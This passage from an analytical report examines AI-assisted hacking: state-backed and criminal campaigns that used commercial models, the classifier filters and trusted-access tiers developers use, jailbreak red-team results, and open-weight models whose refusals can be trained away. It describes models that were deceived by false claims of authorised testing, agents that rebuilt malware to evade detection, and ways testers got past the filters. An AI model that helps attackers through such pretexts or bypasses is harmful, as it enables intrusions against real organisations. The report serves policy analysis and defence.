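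The system automates the steps from a patch to a break-in. A person still had to set it up and supply its access keys, and Google has not tied it to any group or government. It is also easy to detect, because such tools currently give up stealth for speed. Researchers told Wired in November that nobody had yet automated a ransomware attack from beginning to end.

Still, attackers can do a lot of damage through speed alone. In August 2026 attackers began exploiting two flaws in PaperCut, a program that manages office printers, four days after the flaws became public, and they hit hundreds of organisations. According to TechRadar's *Google affirme avoir découvert la première cyberattaque entièrement autonome*, they used AI to write and test the exploit and to draw up a list of targets. In one case they gained administrative control of the network within minutes of first getting in.

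These attacks mostly relied on old weaknesses. John Hultquist, the chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, says that attackers are mostly targeting known, unfixed flaws, but faster and on a larger scale (Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*). Anthropic likewise found that none of the operations it disrupted depended on an entirely new technique. The WordPress exploit was new, but the kind of attack was familiar.

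Attackers are also exploiting more zero-days. Google counted at least eight per month in 2025 and eleven in 2026, with a peak of 22 in August. The count includes zero-days used by spies as well as criminals, and it doesn't show how many were found with AI.

### What state-backed hackers have automated

Cases involving state-backed hackers matter here because they show how much of an attack AI can do for a capable team, and because criminals have copied their methods.

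In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it judged to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology firms, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group got into a small number of them. Its operators had told Claude they were doing legitimate security testing. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each campaign. Claude also made mistakes that a human would have had to catch, such as inventing login details and presenting public information as stolen secrets. Anthropic discovered the campaign through suspicious activity on its service. Some security researchers complained that the company had published no technical traces for others to check.

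Its September 2026 report does include such traces, among them the attackers' internet addresses. It also says that the way of working Anthropic described in November 2025 had spread to every class of attacker it investigated. This is partly because anyone can download free software, such as the attack framework PentAGI, that links a model to hacking tools and coordinates several agents.

One case in the 2026 report involves a group whose methods and targets match Russian state espionage. It went after more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and stole design information from makers of drones and drone parts. Its agents checked whether security products had started to detect its malware and, if so, rebuilt the malware until it went undetected. In part of the campaign, the group redirected guests on hotel wifi to its own servers. Microsoft had already reported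 on that method in July 2026, so Anthropic is not the only source for this part of the account.

Another case shows how unclear the line between state and private hacking can be. Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates, targeted about 50 organisations, including government agencies in several countries. One of their automated workflows searched for flaws in network equipment and produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in one month. Some may be false alarms, because a model can report a flaw that turns out not to be exploitable. But the operators tested some of their other finds in their own laboratory, including several previously unknown flaws in a major security product.

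### Terrorist groups

There is little public evidence that terrorist groups have used AI to hack. Anthropic's 2026 report lists suspected state groups, criminals, spyware vendors, state propaganda institutions and politically motivated individuals, but no terrorist organisations.

*Algorithms and Terrorism*, a 2021 report by two United Nations bodies, found no clear evidence that terrorist groups were directly using AI and treated AI-assisted hacking mainly as a future risk. That was before chatbots became widely available. Since then, Europol, the European Union's police agency, has reported that terrorists and violent extremists use AI mostly to produce and spread propaganda.

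Terrorist groups' record in hacking without AI is also modest, with some exceptions. Israel's military said in 2020 that Hamas, which the United States and the European Union list as a terrorist organisation, had posed as young women online to get soldiers to install spyware on their phones. An outsider, Ardit Ferizi, carried out the best-known hack on behalf of the Islamic State. In 2015 he broke into an American company's server, picked out the details of about 1,300 US military and government employees and passed them to the group, which published them to encourage attacks. An American judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison.

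In 2026, the French-speaking hacktivist used AI to do something similar to what Ferizi had done by hand. Working alone, the hacktivist combined tens of millions of rows of personal data and made a political movement's supporters searchable by name. A terrorist group could follow that example to make a list of people to attack, and it would need one member with a motive and some persistence instead of a recruit with Ferizi's skills.

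The closest documented case involves weapons. In its 2026 report, Anthropic describes a cell in northern Yemen. The Houthis, an armed movement that the United States designates as a terrorist organisation, control most of that region, but Anthropic does not say who the cell's members worked for. The members used Claude Code in place of software engineers to write guidance software for a rocket, running several copies at once, with one writing code and another reviewing it. They test-fired a guided rocket, which appears to have failed, and within hours asked Claude why. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of their requests but not all.

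The Yemeni cell shows that an armed group can organise AI agents as well as a criminal gang can. It used them to improve a weapon that it already had the hardware and expertise to build. That fits the view that terrorists have done little AI hacking because they prefer physical violence, though one cell can't confirm it. If the view is right, terrorists could start doing more AI hacking quickly, because preferences can change faster than skills.

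### The limits of the evidence

Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 67.3% had used AI to make attack tools such as malware, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). Because the study covers only customers Anthropic caught on its own service, it doesn't show what share of criminals use AI or how many customers misused the service without being caught.

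OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024. The case studies in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) are mostly scams and covert influence campaigns, while Anthropic's 2026 report describes a long series of intrusions. The companies may attract different criminals, or their investigators may look for different things. OpenAI also notes that attackers sometimes use several companies' models in one operation. Aur0ra did this, and Anthropic would not have seen the work the gang gave to xAI's or Moonshot's models.

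Nobody routinely sees what attackers do with open-weight models they run on their own machines. The exploit_agent system could use local models as well as commercial ones. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* describes a China-linked group that ran a local model on hijacked cloud computers during a campaign against American medical facilities. Investigators found the model because they were already looking into the intrusion.

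The evidence is also skewed towards careless attackers, because investigators found the material on Aur0ra, the INC and Gentlemen affiliates and exploit_agent on servers or in directories that somebody had left exposed. More careful groups may use AI more skilfully, or may use it less. Several reports can also rest on one discovery. Gambit Security and another firm, CloudSEK, each published an analysis of Aur0ra, but both apparently worked from the same exposed directory, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent findings would be.

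The companies also have interests in what they report. Google and the security firms sell defences, and Google's November report presents its own Gemini as one way to counter the threat. Anthropic has a reason to show that its controls work. It reports that it found no hacking misuse on its most powerful models, Claude Fable and Mythos, and points to the safeguards on them. Those safeguards may well be the reason, but Anthropic would also have found no misuse if it had failed to detect the attackers.

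Some of the information in these reports does not serve the publishers, though. Anthropic admits that its model helped a rocket programme and helped hackers break into organisations. Such admissions are more credible than general warnings about the future. Narrow claims based on recovered logs, such as what Aur0ra's agents did inside a network, deserve the most confidence. Broad claims, such as Hultquist's assumption that all attackers now use AI in some way, may be true, but nobody has counted how many do.

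## Controlling access to models that run on a company's servers

Most of the criminals and spies investigators have caught using AI sent their requests to a company's servers, and the company could in principle have refused them. A company can do this at several points between opening an account and closing it. Each control uses different information, so an attacker who gets past one may still be stopped by another.

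### From the account to the ban

An ordinary customer gives a chatbot company an email address and a way to pay. The company can link the customer's requests and cut off their access, but it learns little about who is typing. When a US government order barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, the company shut both off for everyone. It had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

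The model's trained refusals are the next obstacle, but a model has only the user's words and files, and it can't check with a network's owner that a security test is authorised. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, reports that the model accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than the company's Opus 5. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) reports that hackers, evidently the Aur0ra gang, got Cursor's agent to help them by passing off real intrusions as exercises.

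Refusals also depend on the setting. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 with harmful requests on 16 subjects in seven languages. It responded harmlessly to 99.5% of them in Anthropic's chat app, which adds safety instructions to every conversation, and to 94.7% without those instructions. Hacking was only part of that test. An attacker can make the same request many times, so refusals are a weak barrier by themselves even if they rarely fail.

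Anthropic therefore adds filters called classifiers, which are separate AI systems. On Fable 5.1 they work in two stages. A small detector runs on all traffic, examining the numbers that the model computes internally while it processes a request, and flags anything related to hacking. Anything it flags goes to a second AI model, which Anthropic trained on examples of harmful exchanges, and the two results together determine whether the system blocks the conversation. Anthropic weighted the examples towards long tasks by AI agents because those make large-scale abuse possible. On most of its services, a blocked user instead gets an answer from an older and weaker model, Opus 4.8.

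A filter of this kind checks only the current conversation. It has no information about what the same person did under another name or with another company's model, and it can miss a purpose that becomes clear only across several conversations. Companies fill part of this gap by keeping records and searching them for suspicious patterns, which is how Anthropic found the suspected Chinese state campaign of 2025. Anthropic keeps all Fable and Mythos traffic for 30 days, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*. Because this monitoring works after the fact, attackers may already have what they wanted by the time they are detected.

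When monitoring detects misuse, the company can ban the account and tell the authorities. In June 2026 Anthropic committed to notifying the US government of significant patterns of misuse and giving it threat reports before publication. Anthropic has banned hundreds of accounts for hacking, but a banned user can open another account or use somebody else's. The hacktivist who attacked European political parties used stolen keys to access AI, so blocking those keys would also have cut off their rightful owners.

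### Why hacking is hard to filter

Suppose someone asks a model to prove that a known flaw in a company's login page lets outsiders in. A security tester wants the proof to persuade the company to fix the page, and a thief wants it to break in. Their requests can be worded identically. A better filter wouldn't separate them, because the text doesn't reliably show who is asking or whether the company has agreed to the test.

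Biology poses the same difficulty, but Anthropic could deal with it more bluntly. It launched Fable 5, the first Fable model, with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic explains that misuse could be catastrophic and that the model would still be useful to people with other questions. A similar block isn't practical for software, because customers use Fable heavily for programming, which includes finding and fixing faults.

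Anthropic sorts security work by how much it favours the attacker. Secure coding, patching known flaws and responding to an incident count as benign. According to a summary of the rules by Cycode, a security company that uses Anthropic's models, activities with little or no defensive use, such as writing ransomware or stealing data in bulk, stay blocked for everyone. Between these is a difficult category that Anthropic calls "high-risk dual-use". It includes exploiting vulnerabilities, which defenders routinely do to find out which flaws are urgent. Fable blocks this category for the general public.

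When a company lacks information about a user, a technical detail of the request can sometimes substitute for it. Programmers write software as readable source code and convert it into a compiled binary, the form that a computer runs. The people who maintain a program have its source code, while an outsider attacking a commercial product often has only the binary. Since September 2026, Fable has let anyone search source code for vulnerabilities but has blocked the same search in binaries. Anthropic acknowledges that some people have innocent reasons to examine binaries. The rule also does less to protect open-source software, because attackers can read its source code too.

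Even a very accurate filter would block more honest people than attackers, because honest people vastly outnumber attackers. Suppose one security request in a thousand comes from an attacker, and a filter blocks 99% of those requests and 1% of the rest. Out of 100,000 requests, it would block 99 from attackers and 999 from everyone else, so about ten of every eleven blocks would be mistakes.

Anthropic sets its filters to block some requests that it knows are probably harmless, so that a user who gets slightly past a filter still reaches nothing dangerous. It calls this buffer a safety margin, and made it much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The June order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got past the filters. Anthropic responded with a new filter that stopped their technique more than 99% of the time but caused more false alarms during routine coding.

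### One model in two versions

Anthropic addresses the dual-use problem by selling the same model under two names. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, both released on 9 June 2026, have identical weights. Anyone can use Fable, which has the filters described above. Mythos has some of those filters lifted, and at first Anthropic gave it only to a small group of defenders in Project Glasswing, its programme for protecting important software.

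The arrangement let Anthropic widen access quickly. In April, about 40 organisations had access to the model's predecessor, Mythos Preview, which Anthropic considered too dangerous to release widely, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that the public release came less than three months after the company had judged no existing safeguards sufficient.

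Fable's filters pass flagged requests to Opus 4.8, so they limit the hacking ability a user can reach more than they block requests. Anthropic found that the filters on Fable 5.1 fired throughout its hacking tests, leaving Fable almost exactly as good at hacking as Opus 4.8. It concluded that Fable gives an attacker no more help than the older model. How reassuring this is depends on Opus 4.8's own abilities and safeguards. The INC and Gentlemen ransomware affiliates paid for models including Opus 4.6, an earlier model in the same line.

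The gap in hacking ability between the restricted model and generally available ones has also shrunk. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published vulnerabilities in a test. Opus 5.5, which Anthropic sells to the public with safeguards on, rediscovered 81.3% with them off. Mediasat adds that the two were about equal on Anthropic's other security tests. Restricting one model is therefore no longer enough, and the companies now check who is asking before they loosen the safeguards on several of their models.

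### Trusted access, step by step

The text of a request doesn't establish who sent it or what work they do. Under trusted access, customers prove both to the company, which then lets them do more with the model.

OpenAI started its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. According to OpenAI, the programme used automated identity checks for individuals and gave a limited set of organisations more permissive models. In April OpenAI added levels, and customers at the top level received GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model trained further for security work that refused fewer requests. The programme is now called Daybreak Trusted Access and has two levels, Blue for defensive work and Red for attacks on systems that the customer owns or has the owner's permission to attack.

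An applicant to Daybreak may have to describe their organisation, its security skills and the work it plans, and supply proof of identity. OpenAI weighs this against the risks and considers how much the applicant could strengthen computer security more widely. A large contract doesn't guarantee approval. After approval, an administrator chooses which employees get access. The looser setting stays off until somebody turns it on for a request, so other work continues under the usual safeguards.

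How much Blue unlocks depends on the model. It reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol, for example, but leaves the standard safeguards in place on GPT-6.2 Astra, the model that took over the Zero Energy network in every run. Customers need Red to loosen them. Red customers can also use GPT-5.6 Cyber, but GPT-6 Cyber requires another approval and works only from internet addresses that the customer has registered.

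Anthropic's equivalent had one level until October 2026, when the company divided it into three. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out what each level requires.

| Level | Who can apply | What it unlocks | What the company checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Adults and organisations | Fewer refusals on some models, for work such as malware analysis and sorting reported flaws | Identity, planned work, risk |
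| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organisations | Fewer refusals on the newest models, and specialised Cyber models | The same, with separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber |
| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organisations with paid plans | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether a flaw is real | Photo ID and sometimes a live selfie, or company registration; basic account security |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests and exploit development | Evidence of real testing work, background checks, company-controlled devices |
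| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Tests of critical systems such as power grids and transfers between banks | Everything above, plus an in-depth review with the US government |

Applicants for Red Team Access must provide evidence that is hard to fake. A testing firm can cite a professional accreditation or public credit for a recently discovered vulnerability. A company with its own testers must show that it has a working security programme and that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic prefers sources it can look up independently, and says that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot is usually not enough.

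Approval covers a customer's own systems. A security firm needs separate permission to use the model for clients, who may receive finished work, such as a report, but may not give the model instructions or see its raw answers. Anthropic takes the same approach with Claude Security, a product that scans a company's code with Mythos. Any customer on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can use it without verification, because the customer gets a list of flaws and not unrestricted use of the model.

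Anthropic prohibits some activities at every access level, including extortion, mass destruction of data, physical damage and knocking services offline. It can narrow or withdraw access at any time. Individual researchers, not only institutions, can now apply to use Mythos for defensive work if they have a passport and a paid plan, and Anthropic aims to answer in two days.

### How well the safeguards hold

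A jailbreak is a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. People have found jailbreaks for every generation of models, and Anthropic says it is probably impossible to make a model immune. The company is most concerned about universal jailbreaks, which unlock a whole class of harmful behaviour. More than 1,000 hours of testing before Fable 5's release found none of these, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026).

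The Fable 5.1 system card describes tests by three outside groups. 10a Labs sent more than 6,700 prompts and obtained nothing that an attacker could use as a weapon. Gray Swan's automated attacker got useful answers to 2 of 200 harmful or borderline questions. It also got the model to point out flaws in sample code, which Anthropic allows, but it obtained no working exploits.

Trajectory Labs came closest to a break. Its testers spent about 74 hours trying to make Fable 5.1 reproduce exploits for publicly known flaws and never got a complete one from Fable alone. In four sessions they produced a working exploit, but each time they needed a second, less capable model for the critical parts. Every success was specific to its task and took a lot of manual work.

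Under the cost rule, those 74 hours cost $7,400 at the $100 an hour assumed earlier for an expert's time, or $1,850 for each of the four exploits. That is close to the $2,000 cost of a human expert attempting a whole network, and more than ten times the $168 cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's median run with its safeguards off. The comparison is rough, since the testers were exploring and an attacker would get quicker with practice. But it suggests that imperfect safeguards can still protect small victims by bringing expensive human labour back into attacks that are profitable only without it.

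The testers worked under contract to Anthropic, which also wrote the account of their results. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, examined Fable 5's safeguards separately in June and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong, but Anthropic also reported that judgement to the public. Testers who choose their own methods and publish whatever they find would provide better evidence. Anthropic has moved some way towards this by inviting researchers to submit jailbreaks through HackerOne, a service that handles reports of security flaws.

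Figures on false refusals are less complete. At launch, Fable 5's filters fired in fewer than 5% of sessions, counting those triggered by questions about biology and chemistry and by attempts to copy the model's abilities. The rate was probably higher for security researchers, whose work is more likely to set the filters off. Anthropic later loosened the filters. Fable 5.1 still blocked more defensive coding than Opus 5 did, but Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 produced about 60% fewer security blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing. Anthropic says Fable 5.2 is equally hard to jailbreak. These figures count all blocks, so they don't show what share of legitimate researchers were refused.

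### False identities, resold accounts and weaker rivals

Identity checks make it harder to get access by lying. In 2025, the Chinese state-backed group only had to tell Claude that it was a security firm. To get Red Team Access with the same story, it would need a registered company at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with professional certificates, and a recent contract, report or client reference. A well-funded state could assemble all that or buy a small firm that already had it, but an ordinary criminal would find it much harder. Defense Access unlocks less but also requires far less from an individual, so a criminal might get it with a borrowed identity.

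Verifying a customer's identity doesn't establish what they will do with a model. Peter Williams, who sold his employer's exploit components to a Russian broker, would probably have passed any such check. Companies therefore keep monitoring customers after approving them. Anthropic requires approved customers to let it keep records of their use, unless they already have an exemption, and limits the number of users at the higher access levels. Neither measure would reliably catch an insider who copied results by hand.

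An approved account is also worth stealing or renting out. OpenAI forbids its Daybreak customers to resell access or pass through requests for others, and Anthropic removes customers who serve outsiders without permission. These rules don't stop theft, so both companies have also tightened logins. Anthropic makes customers replace their access keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 Defense Access will stop accepting static keys and require a login method that a fake website can't capture. This is more useful than a ban when a hacktivist has a collection of stolen keys, but it protects only accounts in the programme, and ordinary accounts remain easier to take over.

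These controls bind only the companies that adopt them. After the Amazon report, Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models and found that weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Anthropic reasonably offered this as evidence that the bypass was minor, but it is equally evidence that an attacker refused by one company can get routine help elsewhere. SecurityBrief US reports that security companies complain of the imbalance, and quotes Mark Lambert of ArmorCode as saying that "Attackers have never waited for permission to use powerful AI".

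Anthropic responds that the whole industry should meet one standard. It is drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would rate how much ability a jailbreak unlocks, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easily others can find it. Anthropic also wants governments to write such rules into law and apply them equally to every leading developer. A shared scale would help companies agree on which jailbreaks to fix first, but it wouldn't help them find out whom other companies have banned.

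The strongest defence of uneven safeguards is that an attacker who switches to a less restricted model gets a worse one. In the cost rule, a weaker model lowers the chance of success, so restricting the best models protects some victims even when other models are freely available. The number protected depends on how far the alternatives are behind the best models.

### What honest users give up

Monitoring lets the company read what its customers type. A security team's requests may list its own unfixed weaknesses or include files from a client that has just been hacked, so a month of stored requests would be valuable to anyone who broke into the developer. Forrester warned customers that they now face possible government access as well as safety monitoring. Anthropic's response is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, in which automated monitoring runs in the customer's own cloud storage and the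 company analyses data only when it has substantial evidence of misuse, according to TechRadar's *Fable enterprise user data won't be retained by Anthropic*. Anthropic announced the scheme in September 2026 but had not made it generally available by early December. Individual users do not have this option and must also hand over identity documents.

Small defenders find it harder to get access than large ones. Someone working alone can't apply for either company's Red level, so an independent researcher who develops exploits to prove that flaws are serious can use GPT-6.2 Astra only with its standard safeguards. Anthropic's programme isn't available on its free plan, and its security requirements will be a nuisance for a volunteer who maintains open-source software in the evenings. The target for approving Red Team Access is two weeks, but heavy demand has slowed reviews.

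Foreign defenders can be refused access even when they have done nothing wrong. Anthropic considers the laws where an organisation operates and the risk that somebody could divert the capability or a government could force the organisation to share its access. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These precautions are sensible, because a contractor in a country whose government hires hackers may be unable to refuse to act as its proxy. But they also mean that a firm protecting a hospital's computers in such a country can lose access because of its government's conduct. The US government takes part in every review for the top level of access, so a foreign power company's access at that level depends partly on Washington.

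The companies reply that most defensive work needs no special permission. Anyone can use the ordinary models to review code, patch known flaws and sort security alerts. Anthropic has an easier route for small testing firms that lack an accreditation, and it lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days. Its safeguards team also tells approved customers how to contest a block they think is mistaken, in a letter that Fintable (2026) reproduces. OpenAI has described its approach as an attempt to get these tools to as many defenders as possible.

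Those replies are fair for a company that wants to keep its own systems patched, but weaker for the independent researchers and small foreign firms that find flaws in other people's software. If AI companies turn them down, they can use open-weight models, which are less capable but require no approval.

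## Models outside their developer's control: released, copied or stolen

Filters, monitoring and bans stop working once somebody else has a model's weights, and the developer cannot fix or recall the copies. AISI therefore treats the release of a highly capable hacking model as a permanent risk.

A downloaded model keeps its trained refusals, because they are stored in the weights, but anyone who holds the weights can train them away. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic examined how much effort this takes with GLM-5.3, an open-weight model released in August 2026 by Z.ai, a Beijing company also known as Zhipu AI. The published version refused harmful requests about as often as Anthropic's own models did, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*.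 Simple tricks got past those refusals in 64% to 100% of attempts, with a plain cover story working least often, but the same tricks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. After the researchers altered the weights, the refusal rate fell to 6%. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, adds that the altered model could still do most of its normal work.

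Anthropic competes with Z.ai and sells only closed models, so it has a reason to stress this point. But CAISI (2026) wrote of the earlier GLM-5.2 that people who host an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, no matter how robust those safeguards are.

Many criminals wouldn't need to alter a model to use it for hacking. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, refused one of AISI's tasks, the testers tried again a few times until it complied. SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its offensive hacking tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that the testers couldn't finish the benchmark, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. A security consultant told Axios that within days of GLM-5.2's release, hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easy it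 was to jailbreak (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026).

### How far behind the open models are

Open-weight models appear to be only months behind closed ones at hacking, and they would matter much less here if the gap were years. AISI published its first estimate of the gap in July 2026, after testing GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. A technically minded beginner could solve the easiest 18 tasks, while the hardest eight usually take ten years' experience. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

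On The Last Ones, the simulated company network, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled and finished about level with Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months old. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been a leading hacking model even when new. AISI estimated the overall lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

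AISI cautions that it has only a few ranges, and that a model may stall on one because it can't hack the next machine or because it loses track of a long plan. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it has probably underestimated them slightly. Most importantly, the closed models in the comparison came before the jump in ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026, and AISI does not predict how soon open models will make the same jump.

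Open models can lag the best ones by fewer months without getting closer in ability, because the best ones are improving faster. In late 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking task the leading models can handle doubles every eight months. At that rate, they can handle tasks 1.7 to 2.4 times as long as a model six to ten months behind can. AISI later estimated a doubling every 4.7 months, at which rate a lag of four to seven months means the leaders can handle tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long. This rough calculation suggests that the gap in ability has stayed about the same or grown a little while the gap in months has shrunk. The gap in months matters more to potential victims, because it determines how long they have before anyone can download a given ability.

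Open models are also cheaper. At the developers' own prices, the long range run that cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6 cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Among short tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. On the tasks that Opus 4.5 shared with DeepSeek V4-Pro, Opus cost $12.50 and DeepSeek cost 28 cents. A low price can make up for a low success rate. If a $1.19 run worked one time in 100, a success would cost $119 on average. However, a model that fails on one network because it lacks skill will often fail on similar ones too.

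Moonshot AI, another Beijing company, announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish its weights by 27 July. AISI and CAISI tested it together between those dates.

| Model | Average steps on The Last Ones (of 32) | Complete takeovers | ExploitBench score | Code execution on ExploitBench's 41 flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | none | 24% | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 of 10 | 32% | 0 |
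| Strongest American models, July 2026 | 28.5 | 6 and 7 of 10 for the best two | 76% | 20 on average |

The testers concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it and gave it initial access. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying to write exploits or attack the network. The two institutes' rating of its overall hacking ability is less certain than other models' ratings because it comes from ExploitBench alone. With only one takeover in ten attempts, the true takeover rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. If it is 10% and a run costs about as much as GLM-5.2's did, each success would cost $460, far below the $3,300 estimated earlier for a human expert.

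### GLM-5.3

GLM-5.3 came out a few weeks after Kimi K3 and did better. On ExploitBench it built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts, while Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview did so in 56. A difference that small could easily be due to chance. On a harder private benchmark, Fasano and colleagues recorded success rates of 6% for Mythos Preview, 4% for GLM-5.3 and zero for Kimi K3.

They also had researchers use the model as an attacker might. In one session, according to Kumari, GLM-5.3 found several flaws in a browser and combined them into an exploit that could read files from the computer of anyone who opened a malicious page. In another, a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, used public information about two known browser flaws to produce a working exploit in eight hours. This took 20 minutes of a person's attention and cost $20.40.

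Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 multi-stage attacks. The model refused none and completed three at least once. GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten on a similar but not identical set, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. In August, Kimi K3 had become the first open model to complete such an attack, according to Realtid's *Kinesisk AI hackade nätverk i test*. Kimi K3 made progress but solved nothing on FrontierCyber, Irregular's test with real software and hardware, according to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*.

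Estimates of GLM-5.3's lag differ. The Straits Times gives the US government's figure as about four months, roughly the time between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimates six to seven months on a scale that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests. Lags on general ability can be longer. In May, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind on a mixture of hacking, programming, science and mathematics, according to Signal and Syntax (2026).

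Epoch's longer estimate may be more accurate for new flaws, because GLM-5.3 relies heavily on memory. Irregular told it not to use memorised code, but it repeatedly did. In one test, with flaws planted in open-source software, recalled code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs. ExploitBench uses published flaws, so GLM-5.3's near-tie with Mythos Preview on that benchmark may overstate its ability to exploit unpublished ones.

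Closed models have improved since then. Help Net Security reported in early December that two OpenAI models had taken over AISI's hardened Zero Energy network. If open models stay four to seven months behind, then by the middle of 2027 anyone will be able to download one that can do the same.

### What it takes to run one

Clark writes in *Import AI 465* that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. Developers usually train a model with fairly precise numbers, but a user can round each one to half a byte without losing much quality. That brings the file to 1.4 terabytes (trillion bytes), the download size Forkast gives. An ordinary laptop has about a hundredth as much memory.

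The model can answer at a useful speed only if all of it fits in the memory of specialised AI chips. The widely used Nvidia H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so the weights alone fill 18 chips. The chips also need room for the text they are working on, and data centres usually install them in servers of eight, so three servers with 24 chips are a realistic minimum. If each chip rents for $3 an hour, the set costs $72 an hour, or about $52,000 a month. At $30,000 per chip, buying them would cost $720,000 before networking, electricity and cooling.

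GLM-5.3 is smaller. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) says that Z.ai built it on the same 700-billion-parameter base as GLM-5.2. With its parameters rounded, the model takes up about 350 gigabytes. One eight-chip server can run it, at about $24 an hour on the same assumption. But Tom's Hardware says that running an altered GLM-5.3 at a workable speed would take an enormous amount of computing power.

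That is a serious obstacle for a teenager or a hacktivist but a small one for a gang. The affiliates of INC and The Gentlemen who spent $23,920 on commercial models could have rented the Kimi K3 servers for two weeks for the same money, or the GLM-5.3 server for six weeks. The servers can also run many agents at once, so a busy gang would pay much less per intrusion than an occasional user. Smaller models like GLM-5.3-Flash need less hardware, which makes the obstacle smaller still.

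Attackers don't need their own hardware to use an open-weight model, because many companies run these models on their servers and sell access by the token. These companies can screen requests and ban customers, much as the original developer would. But since anyone may offer the same model, a banned customer can move to a competitor with looser rules.

Governments could restore some control by requiring cloud companies, which rent out computers over the internet, to check who their customers are. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who train very large models. These checks would give police a name to investigate after an attack and make it harder for banned customers to return. The cloud company would still learn little about what customers do with the rented machines, because two dozen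 chips running a hacking agent look much like two dozen running a customer-service chatbot. The checks would also miss attackers who break into someone else's account, such as the China-linked group that ran a local model on hijacked cloud computers.

A group that buys its own chips would avoid identity checks. Scher (*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, 2026) knows of no method for reliably finding every cluster equivalent to fewer than eight H100s. He was considering secret AI research, but one eight-chip server, just above that size, could run GLM-5.3. Identity checks would mostly catch people who are short of money or careless. They still seem worthwhile, because that includes many individuals and hacktivists, and because a gang that has to buy hardware and keep it running somewhere gives police more to find.

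### Copying a model through its answers

Developers can copy some of a closed model's abilities without obtaining its weights. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many requests, collects the answers and trains its own model on them. These worked examples would have been expensive to write from scratch, and the requests can look to the strong model's owner like ordinary customer questions. Companies also distill their own large models to make small, cheap versions, but Anthropic and OpenAI forbid customers to build rivals this way.

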